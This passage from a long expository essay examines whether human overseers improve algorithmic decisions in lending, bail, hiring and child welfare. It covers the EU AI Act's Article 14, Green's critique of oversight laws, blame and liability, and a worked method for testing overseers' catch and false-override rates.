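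It is harder to defend another pattern in the overrides. In the courts that seemed to use the scores most, the gap between sentences for black and white defendants grew, partly because judges were more often lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards black defendants with the same scores. (Across the state as a whole, the researchers found no change in racial disparities.)

Virginia's courts never decided by score alone, so the study could only simulate doing so. Comparing judges with algorithms is also difficult for a more basic reason. If a judge detains someone, nobody finds out whether that person would have committed a crime if released. Similarly, a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes are seen.

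Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, avoid part of the problem by randomising. In an invented example from the bank, a computer randomly divides 1,000 applications into two groups of 500, and officers see the model's score for only one group. They approve 400 applications in each group. Of the applicants approved without the score, 40 default and 360 repay, compared with 30 who default and 370 who repay among those approved with it.

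Because the split was random, both groups contained about the same number of people who would have defaulted. If 10 fewer of them got loans in the second group, the officers must have refused 10 more of them. By the same logic, the officers refused 10 fewer good payers. The score therefore prevented about 20 errors per 500 applications, and the bank can work this out without knowing how many errors the officers made in total.

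The method measures the algorithm alone less exactly, because no outcome exists for someone the algorithm would have approved but the officers refused. Researchers can still calculate the best and worst results the algorithm could have had, and the range between them is narrow when the officers and the algorithm mostly agree.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this to 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release someone on a promise to return or to require cash bail. In a randomly chosen half of the cases, the judge saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, which scores people using their age and nine factors about their criminal history.

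Showing judges the algorithm's recommendation raised the share of their decisions that matched it from about 70 to 75 percent, but their error rate stayed the same. They were no better at predicting who would miss a court date, commit a crime or commit a violent crime.

Following the score's recommendations alone would have led to worse decisions than the judges made. For missed court dates and violent crime, this held even under the assumptions most favourable to the score. Its main error was recommending cash bail too often for people who would have stayed out of trouble. A large language model deciding in place of the judge also did worse than the judges.

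This is the clearest case here of people beating the algorithm, and it shows that software does not always predict better than people. It is weaker evidence about today's AI, because the assessment is a simple points system and language models have improved a great deal since 2024. The figures also come from interim data, which the researchers present as an illustration of their method and not as the trial's final result.

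### Recruiters at a Danish job portal

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies handled over 27 months by recruiters doing their ordinary work at the Danish company Jobindex. The recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, software has shown them 100 recommended candidates before they search, which they can examine or skip.

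The measure of gender balance was the share of women in the database whom recruiters contacted, divided by the same share for men. A ratio of 1 means that women and men were equally likely to be contacted, and a lower ratio means that women were less likely to be.

| Who chose the candidates | Ratio of women's chance to men's |
|---|---|
| The software alone (its top recommendations) | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.813 |
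| Recruiters who examined the recommendations, then searched | 0.854 |

The combination came closest to parity, which seems to contradict the Joint Research Centre's experiment, but the recruiters also ran their own searches after checking the software's list. Among the candidates they contacted from the list, the ratio was 0.791, which was better than the software's own ranking but no better than recruiters achieved without the software. Among the candidates they found in their own searches, the ratio was 0.876, which raised the overall figure. An overseer who could only accept or reject the recommendations could not have raised it this way.

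The recruiters also had some protection from their own prejudices, because Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs and gender. The Joint Research Centre showed its participants each applicant's gender and nationality.

The comparison between the two groups of recruiters is shaky, however, because they chose when to look at the recommendations, based partly on the industry and how difficult the vacancy seemed. The ratio compares contacted candidates with everyone in the database, not with everyone qualified for the job. If recruiters looked at the recommendations more often for nursing jobs than for plumbing jobs, the combination of recruiter and software would look fairer even if the software had no effect. Jobindex could settle this by hiding the recommendations for a random selection of vacancies.

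The company also doesn't know whom employers eventually hired, so the study can't show whether the fairer lists were also better. Candidates on more balanced lists were very slightly more likely to respond positively, which gives no sign that they were less suitable. The researchers also had to infer many candidates' gender from their first names.

### When does checking help?

The best evidence that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes in real work comes from an accident. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a tool to help staff on its child welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate. It scores each case from 1 to 20 based on official records. If it estimates a high enough risk that a child will have to leave home, staff must investigate unless a supervisor approves otherwise.

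The county later found a fault that had put wrong values into some of the calculations, often a zero where a family did have a record. Most scores were right or nearly right, but some were wrong enough to change whether a case fell into the mandatory group. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the score staff saw with the one they should have seen. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

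The workers had no way of knowing about the fault, but they had heard the call and could look up the official records that the tool had misread. A worker who saw a long history of police visits next to a low score had good reason to distrust the score. Anyone who checked the records could see these errors, whereas a fake hotel review that the software labels genuine may contain nothing to make a human reader suspicious.

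The study used past records rather than a controlled trial. It also defined a wrong score as one that differed from what the tool should have calculated, which isn't the same as a wrong prediction about the child. So it shows that staff noticed faulty inputs, but not whether they would notice when a correctly calculated score was a bad prediction. That is a harder task, and the judges in Dane County had little success with a similar one.

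The hotline staff also knew what the caller had said, which wasn't among the algorithm's inputs. Having such extra information is probably the most important condition, because an overseer who has only the algorithm's inputs, and is worse at interpreting them, can improve on its results only by luck. The participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment were in roughly that position. But extra information isn't enough on its own. The radiologists had it and still gained nothing on average from the AI, because they combined it badly with the AI's output.

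That suggests the overseer should supply information the algorithm lacks. At the bank, an officer could find out why an applicant's income fell last year and enter the reason into the model, instead of weighing it against a score in her head. None of these experiments tested exactly this arrangement, though the better results for divided tasks in Vaccaro and colleagues' newer analysis are consistent with it.

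The overseer also has to be about as good as the algorithm, or better, on the cases she decides, but she can be worse on the others. Radiologists did worse than the AI overall but better on cases where it was uncertain. Similarly, a loan officer might be worse than the model on typical applicants but better on newcomers to the country.

As algorithms improve, fewer overseers will meet this condition. Most of the systems in these studies were weak by the standards of late 2026, including a points score with nine factors on criminal history and a statistical model trained on 528 people. If the pattern in the meta-analyses holds, then with better algorithms, human review will reduce accuracy on more of the tasks where it now helps. A language model that can read the whole file, including the letter that explains the missed payments, would also have much of the information that only the officer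 used to have.

There is less evidence on professionals working with newer models. The physician trials described earlier don't help here, because neither had a group working without ChatGPT. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports more encouraging results from a study of more than 2,100 written medical cases. In that study, groups that mixed clinicians with AI models were more accurate than clinicians or AI alone, because the two made different kinds of errors, which cancelled out.

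In such a group, a clinician can contribute even if she is less accurate than the AI, as long as she makes different mistakes. But pooling diagnoses differs from oversight, in which one person sees the AI's answer and makes the final decision. To get the benefit of pooling, a hospital would have to record the clinician's diagnosis before she saw the AI's, combine the two by a fixed rule, and accept that the result would sometimes differ from her diagnosis.

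## Is the law wrong to rely on human overseers?

The experiments give lawmakers little reason to assume that a person will improve an algorithm's decisions. Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that the assumption is itself harmful, because it makes it easier for governments to adopt bad software. Green bases this argument on a survey of 41 documents: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court rulings on risk scores in American criminal justice and child welfare.

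| What the documents do | Number | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | A token reviewer is enough to escape the restriction, and in most of the disputed public systems a person already makes the final decision. |
| Stress the person's discretion | 14 | People who are free to override an algorithm tend to override the wrong outputs. |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Nobody defines "meaningful", and its usual ingredients either don't improve decisions or are very hard to achieve. |

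Those ingredients are the power to override, an understanding of the algorithm, and a willingness to weigh all the other evidence. Green casts doubt on the second, which sounds the most promising, by citing studies in which explanations led people to trust an algorithm more even when it was wrong.

Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Many laws let a government use an algorithm in serious decisions as long as a person oversees it.
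2. This protects the public only if the person can catch the algorithm's errors and biases, and adapt the decision to the individual.
3. Most research suggests that people can't do this reliably.
4. So the condition doesn't provide the protection it promises.
5. Meanwhile, the overseer's presence reassures the public and gives agencies and vendors someone to blame.
6. Oversight rules therefore help flawed tools into use, and lawmakers should stop treating them as the main safeguard.

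The third step is a little too strong. Green mentions that hotline staff in Allegheny County noticed faulty scores, but treats them as an exception. Vaccaro and colleagues' later meta-analysis is less bleak, and suggests that the result depends largely on whether the person or the algorithm is better at the task. The fourth step requires only the weaker premise that nobody should assume an overseer is effective without testing.

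For the fifth step, Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years. The court worried about errors and due process, but allowed judges to use the score as long as they exercised discretion and saw a list of concerns about it. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that the score is pointless if it never changes a sentence, and raises the court's own concerns if it does. This dilemma is slightly overstated, since a judge could let the score tip a close case without basing the sentence on it alone. But telling judges to be careful does not improve the score.

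In a more brazen example, Austria's employment service praised its job-seeker sorting algorithm as objective and precise, then called it a mere "second opinion" when the public objected.

Such cases show that officials point to the overseer when they defend a tool, but not that anyone would have rejected the tool without an overseer, which the sixth step requires. Austria might have gone ahead anyway and justified the tool some other way.

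Green also raises an objection that no improvement in oversight could answer. Some critics of facial recognition think the police shouldn't have it at all, however well it works. They would object even more to a camera network that correctly identified every person at a protest, though its overseer would have no errors to correct.

### Green's alternative

Green proposes replacing the reliance on human overseers with institutional oversight, under which an agency must justify an algorithm before adopting it. Green does not want governments to remove the overseers and let the algorithms run alone.

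Suppose a welfare office wants software that flags suspicious claims. It would first have to write a report showing that this use shouldn't be banned outright and that an algorithm suits the decision. Whether an algorithm is suitable depends on how much individual judgment the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, relative to the stakes.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
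|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | A person decides, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | A person decides alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, mainly or alone | A person decides, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

Green presents these as the extremes of a continuous range and gives no numbers for where one box ends and the next begins.

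If the office wants its staff to work with the software, it also needs evidence that they can. Green suggests cheap laboratory experiments with ordinary people to find the obvious problems, followed by experiments with the officials who would use the tool. The office should go ahead only if these experiments suggest that decisions will improve, and it should then keep tracking overrides, for instance to see whether they differ by race.

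The public, or a body answerable to it, would then review the report, and the office could not use the software without approval. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's permission before using surveillance technology. National agencies could publish a proposal, take comments and explain how they had responded, as American agencies already do for new regulations.

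This would make it harder to adopt a tool by promising human oversight that no one actually provides. It would also be slow, and Green concedes that nobody yet knows how to involve the public properly. Claimants whom the software wrongly flags may be too few, or too unpopular, to sway a council vote.

### Who takes the blame?

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was crossing a road in Arizona with her bicycle. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency, and video showed her looking down just before the crash. Within days the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault, but left open the possibility of charges against the driver. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's own automatic braking had been switched off while Uber's system was driving.

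*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses this case to describe a pattern in how people assign blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure she had limited power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

Elish finds the same pattern in the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, which made the accident much worse, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct reading of the water level in a crucial tank, and the substitute reading was misleading. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident and kept the reactor running.

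Green describes a more recent case from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false face match. The software companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Suppose a detective rejects nine out of ten false matches and accepts every true one. Of 100 matches, she would confirm about 14, and about 10 of those would be wrong. The decision to buy the system did more to cause such an arrest than any carelessness by the detective.

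The same worry has come up about AI in hospitals. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes a medical chatbot that recommends a drug the patient shouldn't take, and a nurse who gets the blame because catching such mistakes is now part of the job.

Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s a software fault caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses, and the lawsuits and headlines focused on the machine. Elish suggests that this was partly because the story became public only after months of inquiries, and partly because the technicians had almost no way of knowing about the fault. Elish is writing about public blame, not legal liability, and acknowledges that automation has made flying much safer overall.

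Making overseers legally liable might do little good. Corrêa and colleagues say liability serves to compensate victims and deter bad conduct. A loan officer's salary won't compensate many people, and the threat of a lawsuit can't make her notice an error that her screen doesn't show. Liability could also distort her decisions. If she is liable for wrong refusals but not for bad loans, her safest course is to approve nearly everyone. If her employer also punishes her for overrides that go wrong, she has reason to accept whatever the model recommends.

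Green would still hold operators accountable for their own conduct, but less strictly if the agency should never have used the tool or had no reason to expect that anyone could oversee it. This seems right, though it requires someone to look beyond the operator. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which an AI system left overseers with six, four, two or one possible interventions. When participants had only one option, they held the AI and its developer no more responsible than when they had six.

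The AI Act puts its duties and fines on organisations, not on the individual overseer, but it doesn't settle who compensates a victim. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) recounts that the European Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025. A revised Product Liability Directive remains, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026. It requires companies to disclose evidence and lets courts presume that a product was defective where technical complexity makes proof too difficult.

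Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, expects private contracts to fill some of the gap until the high-risk rules start. A supplier could promise to pay its client if its human overseers fail. The payment has to make up for failures that the client can't prove. If each failure costs the client €10,000 and it can prove only half of them, the supplier has to promise €20,000 per proven failure to cover the loss on average. But courts in some countries won't enforce a promise to pay more than the actual loss. The client could then collect only €10,000, and the promise would no longer help it tell a supplier with real overseers from one without.

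### The legal critique of Article 14

Green wrote before the EU adopted the AI Act. Laux and Ruschemeier analyse the final text and focus on the duty to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias.

The duty covers only awareness of automation bias. A bank that halved its officers' caseload would probably reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may treat the duty as a requirement to give notice of the bias.

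The duty also falls on the provider alone, although the deployer controls causes of automation bias such as workload and training. As a partial fix, Laux and Ruschemeier propose that courts interpret the deployer's existing duty to train and support overseers as including help with automation bias. They call this reading plausible, and the law's wording doesn't support a much stronger claim.

A breach would be hard to prove. Awareness is a state of mind, and one bad decision rarely proves automation bias, since the officer may just have misjudged the file. Showing a bias normally requires evidence from many decisions, and re-enacting the work as an experiment would be expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to depend on psychologists, who could examine the officer's working conditions and the system's time stamps. A log of an officer confirming forty refusals in three minutes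 would be fairly persuasive evidence.

Even then, somebody has to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a provider's hiring software is supposed to select every group at a rate of at least 80 percent of the most successful group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and the software picks four men and three women. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, so the software has missed its target, but one more woman would have made the rates equal. An overseer who lets the result stand may have deferred to the machine, or she may have sensibly decided that a difference of one person among twenty applicants is too small to prove anything. The provider's 80 percent target isn't the legal test either, because EU discrimination law depends more on context than on a fixed ratio.

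This problem is worse for errors of judgment than for errors of fact. When a model confuses an applicant with another person who has the same name, the file contains the right answer, so an authority could test whether overseers find it. An authority could not test overseers this way on whether a 19-year-old deserves leniency, because that question has no such answer.

Laux and Ruschemeier also object that automation bias is the only bias mentioned in the Act. A provider can protect itself by urging overseers to doubt the system, while the deployer and the applicants are harmed whenever an overseer overturns a correct result. They conclude that the Act in effect treats wrongly rejecting a machine's advice as less serious than wrongly following it. That may be a deliberate preference for human control, but an applicant who would have repaid loses the loan whether the officer wrongly rejected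 the advice or wrongly followed it.

They want the technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that the duty covers other biases and changes with the evidence. This is still possible because the standard on human oversight is a draft.

### The case for keeping the overseer

Green's criticism fits the GDPR better than the AI Act. Under the GDPR, adding a person can free an organisation from the rules on solely automated decisions, whereas the AI Act grants no exemption for having an overseer. Its overseers deal with the risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. Gaube and colleagues also describe oversight as one layer of a larger system, which can include developers who watch for declining performance and compliance staff who can order changes. If those layers work, the officer at the end doesn't have to be brilliant, as long as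 she doesn't add many errors of her own.

A human overseer may also be worth having for the rare occasions when something goes badly wrong. Most experiments measure performance on ordinary cases, so they miss this benefit. In the first example, the officer's review raises the bank's errors from 100 to 115 per 1,000 applications. If the bank receives 1,000 applications a month, she adds 15 errors a month. If a faulty update made the model refuse everybody for a month, it would wrongly refuse 900 good payers. If the officer noticed after two days and the bank went back to the old version, the month's errors would be limited to about 200. She would have prevented about 700 errors, as many as her review normally adds in nearly four years. If such faults happen more often than that, the bank is better off with her.

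This argument is sound, but a person's value in an emergency is only a weak reason to have her approve each decision. A simple alarm on the refusal rate would catch the same fault without spoiling 15 decisions a month. Someone would still have to work out what had happened and stop the system, but she could do that without reading every file. The argument is a better reason to give someone the power to halt the system, which Article 14 does.

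Corrêa and colleagues add that a person can respond to circumstances missing from the software's data. A teacher who sees a pupil's marks fall can ask why, and may learn that the pupil is looking after younger siblings. An overseer can also answer to people for a decision, provided she has enough control over it to do so honestly.

The wording of Article 14 also supports the defence, because it requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system. Laux and Ruschemeier read effectiveness as the legal standard, and argue that the requirement means nothing if nobody checks whether the measures work. If the courts agree, an override button and a trained recruiter won't be enough. A provider could reply that the Act requires only that effective oversight be possible. No court has decided the point, and the rules don't apply yet.

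Much of the criticism still holds. Corrêa and colleagues defend oversight as a crucial part of AI governance, yet they also find that the Act doesn't guarantee the overseer enough time, says little about how the deployer should organise the work, and doesn't require the provider and deployer to plan oversight together before first use. In their account, the overseer is the "last and weakest link" in the chain. Bauer points out that authorities can see whether a company appointed and trained someone, but not whether that person could catch an error. Checking a tool's outputs also cannot settle whether anyone should be using the tool.

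### Compared with what?

The law may be right to rely on human overseers even though they often fail, because someone who misses most of a model's errors can still reduce the total. The officer from the first example corrects 30 of the model's 100 errors but adds 45 of her own, which leaves the bank with 115. A colleague who also corrects 30 but adds only 9 would leave it with 79. The bank should keep the colleague, but it would make fewer errors without the officer.

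The answer also depends on what would replace human overseers. The colleague is an improvement over the same model running alone, but not over a model that makes 60 errors, if the bank could buy one with her salary. For a public agency, the realistic alternative may be no algorithm at all, or one like Michigan's, which accused people of fraud with nobody checking and was nearly always wrong.

Institutional oversight needs the same scrutiny. Green compares human oversight as agencies practise it with public review as it should work, but council members can rubber-stamp a report as easily as an officer can a refusal. The two kinds of oversight also catch different problems. People at a public hearing might have asked whether Allegheny County should score families at all, but they couldn't have noticed that a particular family's score didn't match its file.

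Green's proposal keeps overseers wherever evidence shows that they help, so Green and defenders of the AI Act disagree mostly about who has to produce that evidence, and when. Green would presume that oversight fails until the agency shows otherwise. The Act largely leaves companies to judge their own oversight, though an authority may question it later. Green has the better case, because the organisation has the staff, software and records, and can run a test far more easily than an outsider can reconstruct a failure.

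Green's comment on *Loomis* suggests that evidence about an overseer matters most when a court wouldn't allow the tool without one. The court then needs good grounds for believing that the overseer makes the tool acceptable. A regulator could similarly ask whether the bank's model would be acceptable if the officer approved every output. If so, she is an extra precaution, and the bank loses little if she is mediocre. If not, the case for using the model depends on her, and the bank should have to show how many errors she catches and how many she adds.

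## How can human oversight be designed and tested?

An organisation can test whether its overseers prevent more errors than they cause. Walter (2023) proposed in *Human Oversight Done Right* that the draft AI Act require such a test for every high-risk use. The test would show whether people can judge the quality of the system's advice and overrule it when necessary. In its simplest form, it compares outcomes under human oversight with those that would have followed without intervention. If oversight doesn't prevent harm, makes it worse or adds new biases, nobody should rely on it.

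Walter proposes two responses to a failed test. The 2023 brief recommends that the law limit or prohibit human oversight in such cases, which could leave the algorithm to decide alone. Walter's article in The Parliament Magazine says that a system with biases its overseers can't prevent should not go into use in its current form. The second response is safer, because an overseer's failure to correct a model's faults doesn't make those faults acceptable. The first makes sense only where the model is good enough alone and the overseer mostly adds errors. Article 14, as the EU adopted it, doesn't require such a test.

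### Explanations and feedback

Walter also wanted the tests to cover ways of helping overseers, and drew on an experiment with algorithmic advice. *Advised by an Algorithm* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2025) describes the latest version of that experiment. In the main part, 1,263 people in the United States had a minute to estimate how many dots an image contained. The images had between 942 and 3,084 dots, too many to count in that time. After a first guess, participants saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise their own. They did this 16 times and earned more for closer guesses.

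The algorithm counted the dots in three small areas near the edge of the image and scaled up the result. Because the dots were denser in the middle, its estimates were systematically too low. Each participant received one of four kinds of help.

| Help | How closely people followed the algorithm | Accuracy of their revised guesses |
|---|---|---|
| None | (baseline) | (baseline) |
| An explanation of how the algorithm worked | Less closely | No better, possibly worse |
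| The correct answer after each round | Less closely, but with the smallest change | Better |
| Both | Least closely | No significant change |

People who saw the explanation moved away from the algorithm, which suggests they had noticed its bias. But even with that bias, the algorithm outperformed this group in 13 of the 16 rounds, so distrusting it often made them less accurate. The experiment's 2022 write-up, *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good*, concluded that explanation "remarkably decreases" performance. The later version states this more cautiously, because the harm shrinks a lot once the researchers leave out some unreasonably low guesses.

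Feedback showed participants how far off they and the algorithm had been. It probably also gave them a reference point, since someone who knows that the last image had 2,000 dots can judge whether the next one has more. A loan officer wouldn't get much of a reference point, because one applicant's repayment says little about the next. She would also wait years to learn whether a borrower repaid, and would never learn whether the people she refused would have. Feedback is more practical for errors of fact. If the model used the payment record of someone with the same name, a colleague can find that out the same week and tell the officer whether she missed it.

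The group that received both kinds of help did no better than the group that received none. A bank that gives its officers explanations, feedback, warnings and a new dashboard therefore can't assume that the benefits add up, and should test the combination as its officers will use it.

### What an effective overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions that an overseer must meet to reduce risk. The right-hand column of the table lists ways a bank could measure each one.

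| Condition | What it means | A possible measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can change the system or its effects. | Officers override 50 test results, and the bank counts how many of the resulting letters change. |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk. | Her catch rate and false override rate on files with known answers. |
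| Self-control | She can decide on an action and carry it out, which takes sustained attention. | Her catch rate in the first and last hours of a shift. |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk, and gives other interests their due weight. | Her catch rate when an override means extra paperwork, and when it doesn't. |

According to Sterz and colleagues, someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for what happens. An officer whose override button does nothing, or who can't see the relevant facts, is therefore not to blame for the error she lets through. This explains more precisely what goes wrong in Elish's moral crumple zones.

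Self-control depends on the task as well as the overseer's character. If watching a fleet of self-driving cars is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, even a conscientious overseer lacks self-control. An overseer's intentions also depend partly on the employer. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who has to invite only the best candidates and also prevent unfairness, and who may find that the two duties conflict. They also warn that requiring a report after every override can backfire, because an officer may not know how to justify the change.

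The conditions are hard to apply because they require an overseer to have "sufficient" causal power and knowledge, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much is enough. A bank can hardly judge whether an officer knows enough without checking whether she catches errors. The conditions are more useful for working out why she misses them.

The framework by Gaube and colleagues divides the work more finely. Monitoring requires that information is available, that the overseer detects it and that she interprets it correctly. Intervention requires that she is able to act and that a workable action exists. Suppose an officer confirms the refusal of the applicant whom the model confused with her namesake. The error could have survived for any of these reasons:

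- The screen didn't show the date of birth attached to the payment record.
- It showed the date on a tab that she never opened.
- She saw two different dates and took one for a typing error.
- She understood the mistake but lacked permission to change the result.
- She had permission, but the letter had already gone out.

Training would help with the third problem and perhaps the second, but not with the others. If the bank records only that she missed the error, it may send her for training when it should have changed the screen.

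Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template for documenting who monitors what, how often, and what they can do about it. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, the template showed that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other. These trials show that the template can expose gaps in a plan, but they don't show whether overseers catch more errors under such a plan.

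### A test, step by step

A bank could test its loan officers as follows. The numbers are invented, and the officers in the middle row of the results perform like the officer in the first example.

1. **Choose files with known answers.** The bank takes 100 past applications. For approved applicants, it knows who repaid. For refused ones it doesn't, so senior staff have to verify the facts in each file and agree on the right result.
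2. **Prepare wrong outputs.** Each file gets one right model output and one wrong one. The wrong ones should resemble errors that the model really makes, since officers may easily spot absurd ones.
3. **Distribute them.** Twenty officers each review all 100 files. Each officer sees the wrong output for ten files and the right output for the other 90, and the set of ten varies between officers. Every file appears in both versions, so the results don't depend on whether the wrong outputs happened to be in the difficult files.
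4. **Count both kinds of change.** The 2,000 reviews include 200 wrong outputs and 1,800 right ones. The bank calculates the catch rate from the former and the false override rate from the latter.
5. **Vary the workload.** Two more groups of 20 officers do the same with less time and with more.
6. **Repeat the test in use.** After launch, the bank slips a few prepared files into ordinary work each month, and blocks them before any letter goes out. It runs the full test again when the model or the working conditions change.

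| | Wrong outputs corrected (of 200) | Right outputs spoilt (of 1,800) | Errors left (of 2,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| 5 minutes per file | 20 | 36 | 216 |
| 10 minutes per file | 60 | 90 | 230 |
| 20 minutes per file | 100 | 54 | 154 |

In these results, review reduces errors only if officers get 20 minutes for each file. With five minutes, they approve nearly everything and do little good or harm. With ten, they have time to become suspicious but not to check whether their suspicions are right. A bank that tested only ten-minute reviews might therefore conclude that its officers were useless. If a bank compared five and ten minutes but measured only the catch rate, it might conclude that ten was clearly better.

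The count treats all errors alike. A bank that cares more about wrongful refusals than bad loans would need to give wrongful refusals more weight. It should also report error rates separately for each type of error and each group of applicants.

The precision of a measured catch rate depends more on the number of errors in the test than on the number of files. If an officer reviews 100 files and catches three of the ten wrong outputs, her measured rate is 30 percent, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 percent. If a group of officers catches 60 of 200 wrong outputs, the range for the group narrows to about 24 to 37 percent, assuming the officers are broadly alike. Making half the outputs wrong would shorten the test, but the officers would soon notice and become more alert than they are at work. If the model errs in one file out of a hundred, a realistic test needs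 20,000 reviews to include 200 errors, so oversight gets harder to test as the model gets more accurate.

Officers may also try harder because they know about the test. The files in the sixth step reduce this problem, since officers can't tell which of the day's applications is the prepared one. The bank should tell its staff that such files exist, and use them mainly to find out whether the arrangement works. If it punishes people for each missed error, it gives them a reason to override at the slightest doubt.

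### Why a checklist can't replace the test

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) expect compliance checks to fall somewhere between checklists and experiments. With a checklist based on Article 14, an auditor could check in a morning, for example, whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias, whether she has had adequate training and whether there is a stop button.

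The supermarket chain from the earlier example could satisfy all three items even if its recruiter rejected 1,800 people without reading their applications. The items describe what the chain has provided, but her catch rate depends on what she does with it. Adding more items wouldn't solve this. Langer and colleagues point out that one could write endless, ever more detailed requirements about an overseer's skills or the maximum length of her shift.

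One proposal is to combine checklists with experiments, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear result. This seems to put too much trust in the checklist, because well-documented oversight can clearly pass even when the reviewers simply approve whatever the system recommends. A checklist is better at proving that oversight fails than that it works. If there is no way to override the system, for example, the auditor can fail it without running an experiment.

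Experiments also have problems, most obviously the staff time and expertise they require. The bank's test would take nearly 1,200 hours of its officers' time, not counting the work of preparing files and analysing results. It would also need people who know how to design studies, and a small lender is unlikely to employ them. A provider could run one large test for all its customers, but the results might not apply to a customer that gives its staff half as much time as the test did.

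Some of what the law protects also has no agreed right answer to test against. Langer and colleagues use fairness as their example, because it has several definitions that a system can't satisfy all at once. Someone has to choose one before a test can show whether officers spot an unfair refusal. Awareness of automation bias is also hard to test, because it is a state of mind.

It is also unclear how often an organisation should repeat a test, or whether it should do so after a software update or when a new team takes over. Langer and colleagues warn that without agreed standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could always argue afterwards that its own was the best possible. A simple remedy for such after-the-fact arguments would be to make the company write down its test and the result it expects before the overseers start work.

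### The draft European standard

The draft standard prEN 18229-3, the third part of a planned "AI trustworthiness framework", is supposed to provide the detail for Article 14. The British standards body BSI's page on the draft, *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, says it is mainly for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market or into service. The German standards body DIN's page, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), says the draft was published on 7 August 2026 and gives 7 October as the end of the public comment period.

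The table of contents that DIN publishes divides oversight measures into three categories. The examples are from the bank.

| Category in the draft | What it could mean at the bank |
|---|---|
| Retrospective review | An officer checks a sample of last week's refusals. |
| Alert-triggered intervention | An alarm calls an officer when the refusal rate jumps. |
| Continuous monitoring | An officer watches results as the model produces them. |

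Another heading in the draft is "Reaction timeframe". An alert is useless if it arrives too late to act on. In the Uber crash in Arizona, according to Walter's article in The Parliament Magazine, the car alerted its driver to take over 0.2 seconds before the collision. The driver formally had the power to intervene, but no training would have let her use it in that time. The draft also has headings for cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible and for "overload and conflict".

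The draft has a heading for "testing for automation bias", separate from awareness of the bias. This could partly address Laux and Ruschemeier's criticism that the Act requires only awareness. That depends on who must run the test, who is tested, and what result, if any, counts as failing, which the heading alone doesn't show. No heading covers the opposite error of rejecting correct outputs, though the clause on automation bias also covers "human factors". For face matching and similar systems, the draft has headings on blocking unreviewed results and keeping reviewers independent.

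A fact sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists the oversight standard as under development, and CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies responsible, don't appear to have published a final version by early December 2026. They may be able to move quickly, because they have adopted an exceptional procedure for AI standards that lets them skip the final vote if the enquiry goes well (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). Comments from the enquiry then go into the next version. If they use this procedure for the oversight standard, companies may follow a flawed bias test until the second edition appears, even if a psychologist pointed out the flaw in September.

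Outsiders also have limited insight into how the standards are developed. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The request matters more for oversight than for, say, the format of a log file, because whoever decides what counts as an adequate test of oversight also decides much of what Article 14 means in practice.

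### Which design measures have evidence behind them?

Feedback has the most direct evidence of the measures that organisations could adopt, because Biermann and colleagues assigned it at random and measured its effect on accuracy. It is also one of the hardest to provide. Walter recommends it for stable settings, where the task, the algorithm, the data and the people stay the same. Monthly updates to a model would undermine what overseers had learned about it.

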